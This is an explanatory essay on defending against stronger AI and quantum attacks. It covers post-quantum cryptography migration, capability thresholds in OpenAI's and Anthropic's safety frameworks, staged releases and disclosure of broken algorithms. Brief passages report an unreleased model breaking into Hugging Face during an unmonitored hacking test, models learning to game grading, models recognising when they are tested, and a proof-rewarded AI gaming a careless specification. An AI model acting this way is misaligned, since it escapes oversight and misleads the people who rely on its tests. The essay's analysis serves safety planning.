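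AI has changed how much human work such proofs take. The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about twenty person-years, including work on the tools for it. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for writing verified programs, and on 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians use more often. A year later, AI was proving research results in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof.

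A company can accept such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because a small, well-tested program checks every step. This makes it realistic to verify the parts of control infrastructure that every agent has to pass through, such as the gateway, the code that checks signatures and the software that installs updates. People still have to write the specification and check that it matches their intent, which is now the harder part of the work. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs may also produce a useless program that satisfies a careless specification, such as a gateway that stays within the weekly total by refusing every order.

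Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the need for hardness assumptions either. A proof that nobody can break ML-KEM in a reasonable time would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. So far, AI systems have been less useful for proving that problems are hard than for showing that they are easier than expected.

### The risk of committing early

A company that builds for a stronger adversary has to choose its defences before it knows what that adversary will be good at. A chip designer who built in SIKE to resist future quantum computers would have had chips that were useless for key exchange by August 2022. HAWK could have caused the same problem with signatures. Using hybrids or preferring schemes with old, simple assumptions reduces the risk, but both take up space that small devices may not have.

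New algorithms also require new code, which can have new flaws. In late 2023 researchers reported that several programs for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, had a flaw called KyberSlash. The time the programs took to do a single division leaked information about private keys. The algorithm itself was sound, and anyone who could install an update could easily fix the flaw. A company that had put one of those programs in unchangeable memory to protect against quantum computers would have exposed its keys to attackers with ordinary computers.

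The expense is easiest to justify for the few parts that are hard to replace and rarely used. A controller that checks one signature each time it starts can handle SLH-DSA's large signatures, and its maker needs to trust only a hash function for the next fifteen years. For agents that exchange signed messages all day and renew their certificates every month, ML-DSA with a tested replacement ready is cheaper and probably no riskier. The money could also go toward other defenses, since an attacker with a much better AI system would probably look first for an access token in a log file, which larger keys don't protect.

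Planning for a much stronger AI agent is harder than planning for a much stronger codebreaker. Cryptographers can describe a quantum computer's abilities precisely enough to design against it decades in advance, but nobody has a comparable description of what a purchasing agent in 2030 could do with three messages and €10,000.

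## The case for tying safeguards and releases to measured capability

The developer of a purchasing agent in 2030 will at least be able to test it before anyone else uses it. People who hold the third view therefore want developers to measure what each new AI system can do, commit in advance to the safeguards that each level of ability requires, and hold back any system whose safeguards aren't ready.

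The most capable AI systems come from a few companies, which can examine them for weeks or months before release. Cryptographers have never had this advantage. The designers of ML-KEM couldn't test the codebreakers in foreign intelligence services, so they had to imagine what those codebreakers could do. Testing can also save money, because a company doesn't have to pay for protection against an ability that never arrives. Nor does it have to suffer an attack to learn that a safeguard has become too weak.

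The commitment has to come before the test because people judge differently once a model is finished. A developer that has just paid for a long training run, with a competitor about to launch, will be tempted to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor. If it set the rule a year earlier, employees, directors and outsiders can hold it to that rule.

The pump manufacturer could do this on a small scale. Before letting a new model buy parts, it would build a copy of its ordering system with fake suppliers and run 1,000 trials in which it told the model to get round its spending limit. The company would agree beforehand that if any attempt worked, a person would approve every order above €1,000. One success would prove that the model can get round the limit, but even after 1,000 failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate,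 agents making 50,000 such attempts a day would succeed about 150 times a day. The model might also have succeeded with better-worded instructions.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a developer or regulator has committed to stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Setting and using one takes roughly six steps:

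1. The developer picks a harm and works out who might cause it and how.
2. It describes the ability that would make this harm much more likely.
3. It writes down the safeguards that the ability calls for.
4. Its testers try to draw the ability out of each new model, as hard as a determined attacker would, often with some of the model's safeguards switched off.
5. Someone with authority compares the results with the threshold, and the safeguards with the requirement.
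6. The developer releases the model, restricts it or keeps working on the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whatever the release plans. This makes sense because a thief or the model itself could do damage before release. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

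GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains what that means: with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The decision took four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
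| 18 August | Described new monitoring for its strongest models and began rewriting the framework |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and reserved its strongest hacking features for a small group of testers |
| 3 September | Released Astra broadly with stronger protections |

The first step is the most encouraging because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the ability, without waiting for proof (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The new monitoring was also expensive. It checks every fragment of text a model produces, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and needs about 20 per cent more computing (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge whether four weeks was long enough to make Astra safe for the public.

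Earlier in the summer, another model, an unreleased one from OpenAI, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. Constantin reports that nobody was running the monitoring on it because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that testers had reduced the safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. Step 4 is therefore dangerous in itself, and developers need strong safeguards before they know what level of protection the model requires.

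### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry:

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended standard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve current protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests | A strong argument that individuals and small teams don't become much more dangerous |
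| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses | The same argument, for well-funded teams |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, and pursue ambitious security research | A strong argument that covers states, insiders and the AI systems themselves |

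None of the four rows covers hacking or codebreaking, the subjects of Anthropic's best-known restrictions in 2026. A framework can trigger safeguards only for the abilities it lists. Anthropic handled unlisted abilities case by case, as any developer can, but outsiders then have no earlier promise to check the decision against.

The fourth row shows how hard it is to express a concern as a number. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. If developers normally use three times as much computing each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, progress is 9-fold a year, or 81-fold over two years. Doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

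On 10 November Anthropic declared this threshold met, in a share-sale document. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In August it had estimated the acceleration at below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted report and calculated 1.97 from its figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not met the threshold by then. But nobody can measure AI progress to within 2 per cent, so the decision was largely a matter of judgement.

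Acting on expectations is still sensible, because security research and new monitoring take months to set up, and a developer that waits for a measured doubling will start them late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential.

### When the law requires a framework

Voluntary frameworks have already shaped legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, names laws in California, New York and the European Union that build on them. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and justify any material change within 30 days, but lets them choose their own thresholds. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

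The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a legal duty to forecast. Signatories have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk level they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but they have to explain their assumptions. People whose safeguards take a long time to put in place need this information most. The code gives the EU's AI Office access to the developer's full framework, which contains the estimate, but doesn't require the developer to publish all of it, so the pump manufacturer may never see the estimate.

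### Releasing in stages to buy time

A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can release it to some people before others. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

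In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell whether Mythos was much better at finding them. If it wasn't, Glasswing probably helped less than people hoped, because defenders mostly need to find flaws so they can fix them, while attackers need working exploits. Exploits also help defenders decide which flaws to fix first.

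The restriction lasted about two months, but it may have given defenders more time than that, because attackers still had to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. The more important date is when attackers get the same ability without any safeguards, most likely through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. By Epoch's estimate, a typical leading model would have caught up with Mythos Preview around November. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leaders. If they are four months behind, defenders have until about March 2027, or eleven months in total. They may well have less time, since OpenAI already had a Critical model by September.

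OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" and expects it to be brief. Eleven months is long enough to fix many flaws in software that updates itself, but not for the pump manufacturer's suppliers to switch signature algorithms, let alone for the company to replace its warehouse controllers.

Open-weight developers can also try to remove the dangerous ability. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by deleting material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored only 33. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. A likely reason for the small drop is that hacking depends mostly on general skill with software, which a developer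 can't delete without ruining the product.

For open weights, a capability threshold can make a difference only until publication. Moonshot published its model's weights on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led its class on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still add a better classifier or ban a customer after release. Moonshot can't do either for copies that other people are running, and anyone with suitable data can train those copies on knowledge the model lacks.

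### Telling defenders first about a broken algorithm

AI companies have treated their cryptographic discoveries much as they treat dangerous models. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published them on 30 November. Two weeks was reasonable because nobody had to replace anything, and the reviewers only needed time to check the mathematics and prepare an accurate explanation. Rumours of a catastrophic discovery still reached the newspapers two days before publication.

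The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed privately are a harder case. People who find a flaw in software usually tell the manufacturer and wait an agreed period, often 90 days, before publishing, so that customers can install a fix first. Nobody can replace an algorithm throughout the internet in 90 days. If the companies published a practical attack now, criminals could use it long before most organisations were ready. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of Cloudflare as saying that the researchers had been responsible and that people had time before any techniques came out.

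Soghoian objects that the secrecy also does harm. As he understands it, the experts who could explain the danger have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they speak, so everyone else has to work from hints. He expects frightened organisations to rush into an upgrade on the scale of the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing, and to take down important systems in the process.

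The US government has a procedure for choosing between reporting a software flaw and keeping it for its spies. Soghoian considers it tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. If the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, an earlier warning would have allowed an orderly transition. He has no evidence that the agency knew, but his proposal doesn't depend on that.

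Secrecy also works only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, so a third company or a state may soon do the same. This is a reason to keep the period of secrecy short and set an end date, but nobody has announced one.

There is a strong case for withholding the method, but a much weaker one for withholding the names of the algorithms. The pump manufacturer can't use the method, but the names would help it decide whether to replace its P-256 keys before its RSA keys. The names would also show attackers where to look, though they already have a good idea from the NSA's list of algorithms and Google's deadline for P-256.

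### Why tests can miss a jump

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

A test could miss a jump in capability. If an attack takes ten steps and one failure ruins it, a model that manages each step 80 per cent of the time completes the attack in about 11 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 60 per cent. Testers who looked only at single steps would see a modest improvement, while those who looked only at completed attacks would see almost no successes until shortly before the model became dangerous.

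Testers may also get less out of a model than attackers will. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations hadn't used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Allowing several attempts can matter a great deal. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt will probably fail a single trial, but has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two more limitations that better technique won't easily fix: relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise more often than people think that they are being tested.

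The usual remedy is a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy required testers to raise the alarm when a model reached about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, and to test again before its effective compute had grown more than fourfold. A model just below the alarm level at one test would therefore still be short of the danger level at the next. Anthropic dropped the required margin in 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how large it should be.

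Supporters can answer that a developer should treat "we can't rule it out" as a positive result, as OpenAI did with Astra. This rule would be demanding to apply everywhere, since Anthropic wrote in February that ruling out its threshold for automated research had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. But it puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is better placed than the public to reduce that uncertainty.

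### Rules that developers can rewrite

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if it was far enough from the capability thresholds or had the required safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and turned the stricter standards into recommendations for the industry. It now says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research.

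The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and the one for new biological weapons in May. The July revision addressed the case where progress stays constant only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, which is meant to detect runaway acceleration. That reading is defensible, but Anthropic chose it four months before declaring the threshold met. OpenAI began rewriting its framework while Astra was approaching the highest level in it.

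Some revision is unavoidable, but the companies can loosen a rule as easily as they can tighten it. Anthropic's board has to approve changes after consulting a separate trust, and the company has to publish them. California's requirement to give reasons for changes adds some pressure. These measures let outsiders see when a company loosens a rule, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

Anthropic has kept some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Once all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will also delay if necessary to match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the most likely situation and the most dangerous one. Anthropic says it may still pause in that case, and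 it did hold back at the end of November. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of its main training run from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse were good enough.

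### Slowing capability itself

Six weeks is a small part of the year and a half that the pump manufacturer's suppliers need. Some people conclude that developers have to slow down much more. Thresholds help only if adequate safeguards exist for the next level, and these people doubt that any control infrastructure will hold against a system that understands it better than its designers do. If they are right, developers can control only the pace of AI development.

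One reason to tie safeguards and releases to measured capability is the risk that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. If he is right, the test results that every threshold relies on are also less trustworthy than they look.

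In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bases his strategy on the opposite advice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Competitors then often take an interest in the practice. Bengio and Amodei disagree about whether safety-minded employees improve the race more than they speed it up. Both effects are real, and neither side has measured them. If Bengio's readers follow his advice, though, the companies will keep building models but employ fewer people who want to test them properly.

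Amodei wants to slow development but not stop it. He considers a halt infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His proposed law would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. It would limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace the most advanced development. OpenAI has also endorsed "pacing the frontier" through joint action by the companies and incentives from governments.

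According to Johnson, a government could either limit the computing that companies use for AI research or block the training and release of new models until the matching safeguards exist. Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards whoever builds safeguards fastest, and suggests that a federal AI standards centre could decide when a pause is necessary. But that decision would rest on the same imperfect tests. A limit on computing doesn't require anyone to know what a model can do, which is a large advantage if tests miss jumps in capability, though better algorithms would gradually make the limit less effective.

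Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement.

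So far the US government has chosen voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps could make the companies' tests more credible, but none of them limits how fast a company may train a more capable model.

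Moonshot is not among the six companies, and American restraint wouldn't bind it. To address this, Amodei proposes negotiating with China about safety while keeping export controls on advanced chips. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful after something has gone wrong but doesn't slow either side. Anthropic's postponed training run could begin in January, before the minimum standards are due.

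## Will warning come early enough to replace what fails?

Anthropic's delay gives defenders six more weeks. How much that helps depends on how much notice they get and how long they need to replace a safeguard. People who want every safeguard to be replaceable are counting on having enough notice to replace one in time, while those who want to build early doubt that defenders will have it. Testing before release is meant to give defenders more notice.

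### Mosca's inequality

The usual way to compare the two comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that people must migrate before large quantum computers exist, and earlier still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. Cryptographers write the argument as an inequality. Data are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration takes, and z is the number of years until the attack exists.

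Suppose the pump manufacturer's designs must stay secret for 7 years, its migration takes 5 years, and someone will be able to break its old encryption in 8 years. The sum of 7 and 5 is 12, which is more than 8. An adversary who stores the company's traffic from today gets the following:

| Year of encryption | Must stay secret until | Result in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 7 | The secret has already expired |
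| 1 | Year 8 | The secret expires just in time |
| 3 | Year 10 | The adversary reads it 2 years too early |
| 5 | Year 12 | The adversary reads it 4 years too early |

Everything the company encrypts from year 1 until it finishes migrating in year 5 is exposed. To avoid this, it would have to finish by year 1, so it should have started four years ago.

Some safeguards only have to work at the moment they are used. A supplier checks the signature on an order when the order arrives, and a forgery made years later can't change that decision. For such a safeguard x is zero, so the sum is 0 + 5, and the company finishes the replacement three years before the attack arrives. But such a safeguard can still fail the test if its hardware takes too long to replace. If the company needs 15 years to replace its warehouse controllers, anyone with the attack can forge commands to them from year 8 to year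 15.

The inequality assumes that migration starts today, but many organisations start only when something convinces them that they must. If the manufacturer waits four years for a convincing sign, its 5-year migration ends in year 9, a year too late even for its live signatures. The dispute is therefore about how much time will pass between a sign that people act on and the first use of the attack. That time has to be longer than y for a live safeguard and longer than x + y for a secret.

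### How long earlier replacements took

Cryptographers have retired three very widely used algorithms, and each time they had years of warning.

DES became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find any DES key within a day. In 1997 volunteers found one by sharing the search among thousands of computers, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. The two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, failed more gradually, as mathematicians found better and better ways to produce two inputs with the same fingerprint.

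| Algorithm | Early public warning | First public break | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1997 | NIST withdrew it in 2005 but allowed Triple DES, a stopgap built from it, until the end of 2023 |
| MD5 | 1996 | 2004 | Some network equipment still relied on it in 2024 |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | Chrome stopped accepting its certificates in January 2017; US agencies have until the end of 2030 |

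In the three cases, warning came 20, 8 and 12 years before the failure, and replacement took nearly that long or longer. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates about a month before researchers published the first pair of different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash.

The hash function MD5 shows how much replacement time can vary among users of the same component. In December 2008, researchers announced that they had exploited MD5's weakness to create a false certificate authority. VeriSign, whose subsidiary had issued the certificate they exploited, stopped using MD5 for such certificates the same day. Microsoft's forgotten licensing service was still using it when the makers of the Flame malware forged a certificate. In 2024, twenty years after MD5 was first broken, another team exploited it to attack RADIUS, a protocol that checks log-ins on company networks and at internet providers.

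The warnings in these cases may also have been shorter than they look, because the dates come from published attacks. Flame's makers used a variant of the MD5 attack that academic researchers had never seen. Users of the SIKE key exchange had almost no warning before Castryck and Decru broke it in 2022, but luckily it was still experimental.

### Key exchange is fast, signatures are slow

The current transition is split in the same way. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, has offered post-quantum key exchange since 2022. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) put the share of non-automated web traffic using it at over 35 per cent. By December 2026, the share had reached 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare's network, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

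A handful of companies produced most of that increase. Google switched on post-quantum key exchange for everyone in a 2024 Chrome update, and users only had to let their browser update itself. The switch still took real engineering work. Patton and Schwabe note that the two sides now exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key, compared with 64 for an elliptic curve. The browser's opening message often no longer fits in one network packet, which some older equipment handles badly.

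The pump manufacturer can't infer much about its own position from the 73 per cent figure. The figure counts people using browsers, while the purchasing agent is a program that uses whatever library its developers installed. It also covers only the connection to Cloudflare, and the onward connection to a website's own server may use something older.

All of those connections still rely on classical certificates. In October, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, had found the same pattern in products. Suppliers were shipping post-quantum key exchange, but post-quantum signatures lagged, partly because they used to seem less urgent. Valsorda thinks December's advisory moved post-quantum authentication from "later" to "now".

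Signatures are also harder to replace, because issuers, root keys and verifiers all have to change, as they would for the manufacturer's 10,000 agents. Government buyers face another obstacle, because they have to use cryptographic modules that an accredited laboratory has tested against the FIPS 140-3 standard. Encryption Consulting's *PQC Migration Frameworks* (2026) found that as of June no validated module offered post-quantum algorithms in its approved mode.

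The public web may avoid some of the size problem with Merkle tree certificates, which the certificate authority Let's Encrypt has chosen. The authority combines a large batch of certificates in a Merkle tree and signs only the root. Browsers download the signed roots in advance. For a batch of a million, a website proves that its certificate is in the tree by sending about twenty fingerprints, or 640 bytes, compared with 2,420 bytes for a single ML-DSA signature. This suits browsers, which are online and update every few weeks, but a warehouse controller that connects to the internet twice a year would need larger, conventional certificates.

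Some organisations have become much faster since the December warnings. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for being fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, and GeekRadar reports that the company aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March. That suggests a y of about 13 months for a very capable company that controls its own software. But Cloudflare had already worked on the problem for almost a decade, so these are the last 13 months of a long project. The owners of four old Bitcoin wallets were probably the fastest, since each had only one key to replace and needed nobody's approval. According to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes, they moved their coins to safer address formats within hours of the government's warning, after nearly 17 years of inactivity.

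Equipment is slow to replace. NIST's guide to industrial control systems gives their components a life of 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. The average car on American roads is almost 13 years old. Many organisations haven't completed the first step in replacing their cryptography, which is to record which algorithms each of their systems uses. An NSA advisory quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) tells them to do this. Meanwhile, *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) follows 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier deadlines.

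A single figure for migration time is misleading. A few large operators can switch software in weeks or months once the code is ready, but a typical company with suppliers needs a year or more, and some devices will never switch.

### How much warning quantum computers give

A quantum computer needs far more qubits to break RSA than the algorithm itself uses. Real qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, make errors constantly, so engineers build each reliable "logical" qubit from many physical ones. Estimates of how many physical qubits are needed are the best public measure of how close the attack is.

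In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney reduced it to less than one million, for a machine that runs for less than a week. He used the same hardware assumptions as in 2019, including one error in every thousand operations, so the whole reduction since 2019 came from better methods.

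Much of the reduction in qubits came from doing the arithmetic approximately. Earlier versions of Shor's algorithm stored numbers as long as the RSA key, and the 2019 design needed a little over 6,000 logical qubits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed how to work with many small remainders and keep only the leading digits of the result. This cut the logical qubits to a little over 1,000 but required about a thousand times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney cut the number of those operations by a factor of more than 100, so a method that had been mainly of theoretical interest now reduced the resources needed for an attack.

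From 2012 to 2025, the estimate fell a thousandfold, halving about every 16 months. Four papers in 2026 gave even lower estimates by assuming different machines: *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues); *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (from the company Oratomic); *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey); and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues).

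| Estimate | Physical qubits | What the machine would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues, February | Under 100,000 | Uses error-correcting codes that pack logical qubits more densely |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March | From 10,000 | Made of single atoms that the machine can rearrange; slow |
| Xue and Covey, May | 500,000 | Made of atoms in separate modules with links between them |
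| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | 22,593 | Made of "cat qubits", in which one of the two kinds of error is very rare |

Each row of this table assumes hardware that doesn't exist, so the table doesn't show how much time is left. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that makes cat qubits, assume that the rare error occurs about once a century in each qubit, a far lower rate than anyone has measured. If it occurred once an hour, their design would need about 45,000 qubits. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's design assumes every qubit in the grid works, and defective ones would increase the resources it needs. According to the Oratomic paper, today's most advanced processors have a few hundred qubits at most.

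Hardware gives fairly good warning, because companies announce their machines and the gap between hundreds of qubits and tens of thousands is easy to understand. The warning is weaker for the purchasing agent's P-256 key than for RSA. On Oratomic's design, 26,000 atoms could recover such a key in a few days but would need 10 to 100 times as long for RSA-2048. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that recovering a key on the similar curve Bitcoin uses would take about an hour. The warning is also less reliable because a state could build the machine as separate modules, which would be less conspicuous than a single large one. Xue and Covey found that splitting it this way adds only 16 per cent to the running time.

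Expert surveys estimate z as a set of probabilities. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 specialists when a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. On average, the specialists put the probability of this happening in the next ten years at between 19 and 34 per cent, depending on how one interprets the ranges they chose. A company for which x + y is ten years was therefore accepting a risk of roughly one in four. The specialists answered before Gidney's estimate and the four 2026 papers were published, so their probabilities are probably too low now.

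None of this helps against a newly discovered mathematical attack that works on ordinary computers. Outsiders have no new machine to watch, and z drops to zero as soon as someone finds the attack.

### Sudden scores and steady trends in AI

The discoveries behind December's warnings came from AI, so how much notice people get now depends partly on how predictably AI improves. Two benchmarks suggest that AI doesn't improve predictably. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced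 it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

A jump in a score doesn't have to mean a jump in ability. A score of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19 of solving each problem, and 97.6 per cent means odds of about 41 to 1. Odds that grew by 60 per cent every month would get from one to the other in 14 months. The score would be 26 per cent after four months and 70 per cent after eight, but someone who measured it only at the start and end would report a sudden jump in ability.

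Google DeepMind's measurements support the view that capability is rising steadily. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing and investment. But in late November its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, so the index may not keep rising at the same rate.

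A steady trend can still be fast, so a defender needs to know in advance when it will cross the level at which a particular safeguard fails. Epoch found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in hacking. Suppose the pump manufacturer's suppliers need 18 months for a replacement and the trend had led them to expect two years of notice. A surprise of that size would leave them 17 months, one month too few.

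Codebreaking doesn't even have a published trend. HAWK, the hypothesis about 3-SAT and the lattice result arrived within five months, and each surprised specialists. The lattice result was a good warning because its algorithm is useless against the sizes people deploy, so it came before anyone was in danger. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported privately are harder to judge as warnings. Both companies say they look for such flaws because early discovery gives defenders time, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time has gone. The companies also point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

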